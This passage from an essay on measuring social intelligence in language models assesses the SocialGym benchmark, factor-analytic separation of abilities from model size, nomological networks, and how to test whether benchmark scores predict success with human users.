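The families of games in *SocialGym* also rank models differently. The ranking from bluffing games correlates at 0.47 with the overall ranking, and the one from economic games at only 0.04. These correlations are too low to be explained by chance. If the family rankings differed from the overall ranking only because of noise, the correlations would be about 0.95 for bluffing games and 0.82 for economic games, judging by how closely random halves of the data agree.

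The researchers suggest that economic and normal-form games capture social skills that the other benchmarks miss. That may be right, but a stable difference between models does not necessarily reflect a difference in social skill. Bargaining, one of the two competitive economic games, rewards turning down tokens just to stay level with an opponent. The economic ratings also separate GPT-5-mini from the other nine models but do not separate those nine from one another, and the tiny Qwen3-1.7B comes second. I would not expect a correlation with such a ranking to reveal much about social skill in general, so I would give the near-zero correlations little weight.

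The evidence against a single social ability is stronger than the evidence for a social ability separate from general reasoning. This fits Kihlstrom and Cantor's view of social intelligence as knowledge rather than a position on one scale.

### Separating abilities from model size

Kearns proposes a statistical way to approach the problem. It starts from a standard method in psychology, factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities:

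x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is its abilities, and L is how strongly each test depends on each ability. The last term, e, covers whatever affects only one test, such as a confusing answer format. If two tests both measure social intelligence, they should depend strongly on the same ability, and tests of other things should depend on it less.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 of the difficult language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns argues that such a factor mostly reflects model size, and that earlier researchers were wrong to interpret a similar one as general intelligence in machines.

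The proposed alternative, the "structured capabilities model", lets size influence each ability directly. It also rescales the scores, because accuracy can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, Kearns also tried a version that rescaled the scores but left out model size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. The new factors also still rise with size. In a simpler check, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the agreement must come from something else, such as better training data.

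The method also predicted scores on tasks it hadn't seen somewhat better than a rival did, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

One of the factors has its strongest influence on tasks that involve detecting sarcasm, recognising jokes and judging what caused an event. It is the nearest thing in the data to a social factor, but Kearns interprets it more cautiously as "semantic intuition". The analysis was exploratory, so Kearns named the factors only after seeing the results and didn't test a prediction about them.

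A more basic objection is that adjusting for model size may remove part of the ability itself. If larger models understand people better, a company choosing a model for customer service wants that advantage, wherever it comes from. Adjusting for size helps to show whether two abilities are distinct, but ranking models by the adjusted scores would be a mistake.

*SocialGym* includes only ten models, far too few for this method. Explaining scores on its 18 competitive games and six outside benchmarks by two abilities would require estimating 73 quantities. Adding model size would require estimating more, and the sizes of three of the models, all from OpenAI, aren't public.

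MuSR is a much better candidate because the leaderboard that Kearns used also has results for MuSR, MMLU-Pro and GPQA from more than 4,000 models. Researchers could check whether scores on the murder mysteries correlate more strongly with scores on MuSR's stories about misplaced objects, which test theory of mind, or with MMLU-Pro scores, after controlling for model size. That would help settle the dispute over what naming a culprit measures. They would first have to remove near-duplicates, since many models on the leaderboard are slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly for this reason.

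### Writing down the expected relations first

Freiesleben's nomological networks start from theory instead. His procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers write down which narrow tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities.
2. They build a benchmark for each task and check it, for example by comparing it with an independent benchmark of the same task.
3. They combine the task scores into a score for the ability and check whether it correlates with other abilities as expected.
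4. If it doesn't, they revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben illustrates this with reasoning. Drawing on a well-established theory of human abilities, he says reasoning scores should correlate with working memory but not, for example, with social intelligence. Even the low end of the interval for the correlation between *SocialGym* and MMLU-Pro scores is well above zero, so by that standard either the games in *SocialGym* or the expectation must be wrong.

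I think the expectation is too strict. The human theory that Freiesleben uses includes a general factor that makes different abilities correlate, and language models' scores on almost everything rise together. Campbell and Fiske asked only that a test correlate *less* with other abilities. A network for social intelligence could use that weaker standard, and the ten models would then give these results:

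| Expected relation | Result |
|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests correlate more with each other than with general knowledge | True of FANToM (0.73 against 0.58), false of ToMBench (0.73 against 0.83) |
| Theory of mind goes together with success in hidden-role games | 0.90 for ToMBench and 0.87 for FANToM |
| Theory of mind goes together with success in economic games | −0.09 for ToMBench and 0.41 for FANToM |
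| Models that keep secrets in games also recognise private information | 0.65 to 0.77 for PrivacyLens, −0.56 to 0.09 for ConfAIde as first scored |
| Models with higher scores get better results with people | Not tested |

This is only an illustration, since it's easy to draw up a sensible-looking network when the results are already known. Researchers would have to write theirs before running the tests.

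Even then, they would have to decide whether a failed prediction means that the test is bad, the theory is wrong, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature, and the trouble with ConfAIde's scoring supports him. But researchers who always blame the benchmark will never find out whether their idea of social intelligence is wrong.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom has a deeper objection, which Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce the expected correlations, so checking them is at least necessary. Freiesleben also argues that, even without such a cause, a good match with those correlations gives some justification for describing models in human terms. That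 seems reasonable, but a different cause, such as model size, could produce the same correlations.

A human theory may also be the wrong starting point, since abilities that go together in people may not do so in models. Some studies suggest, for example, that language models combine strong reasoning with weak working memory. Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change, but argues that readers will still understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense. They will surely read "social intelligence" that way too.

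Wang and colleagues could already test part of such a network, because their annotators judged each response separately on seven kinds of mental state, on the character's thinking as a whole and on the final behaviour. If understanding and acting are parts of one ability, models that do well on the first should also do well on the second. The correlation between the two sets of judgments would be easy to calculate, but it might be too high because the same people made both.

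### Predicting results with people

None of these correlations involve human partners, and *SocialGym* cautions that its results don't establish transfer to interactions with humans. People played SOTOPIA with GPT-4, but results from one model can't show whether models with higher scores get on better with people.

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) uses interactive evaluations to investigate the closest question, whether making models better at theory of mind helps the people who use them. It cites a human study which found that theory of mind predicts a group's collective intelligence equally well online and face to face. That study measured theory of mind with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the test that hardly correlates with Strange Stories. A theory of mind test can therefore predict something useful about people without correlating with other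 theory of mind tests.

Kearns cites a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues, which found that language models' clinical knowledge did not translate to their interactions with people. Similarly, a model that can identify what a tactful person would say may not be tactful in conversation.

A direct test of whether a social benchmark predicts results among real users would need many models, because each model contributes only one point to the correlation. If the correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. More conversations per model would make each point more accurate but wouldn't make up for having too few models. The users shouldn't know which model they are using, and the outcome should be something that matters outside the conversation, such as whether two people who settled a dispute with a model's help are still keeping to the agreement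 a month later. The researchers should also check whether MMLU-Pro predicts that outcome just as well.
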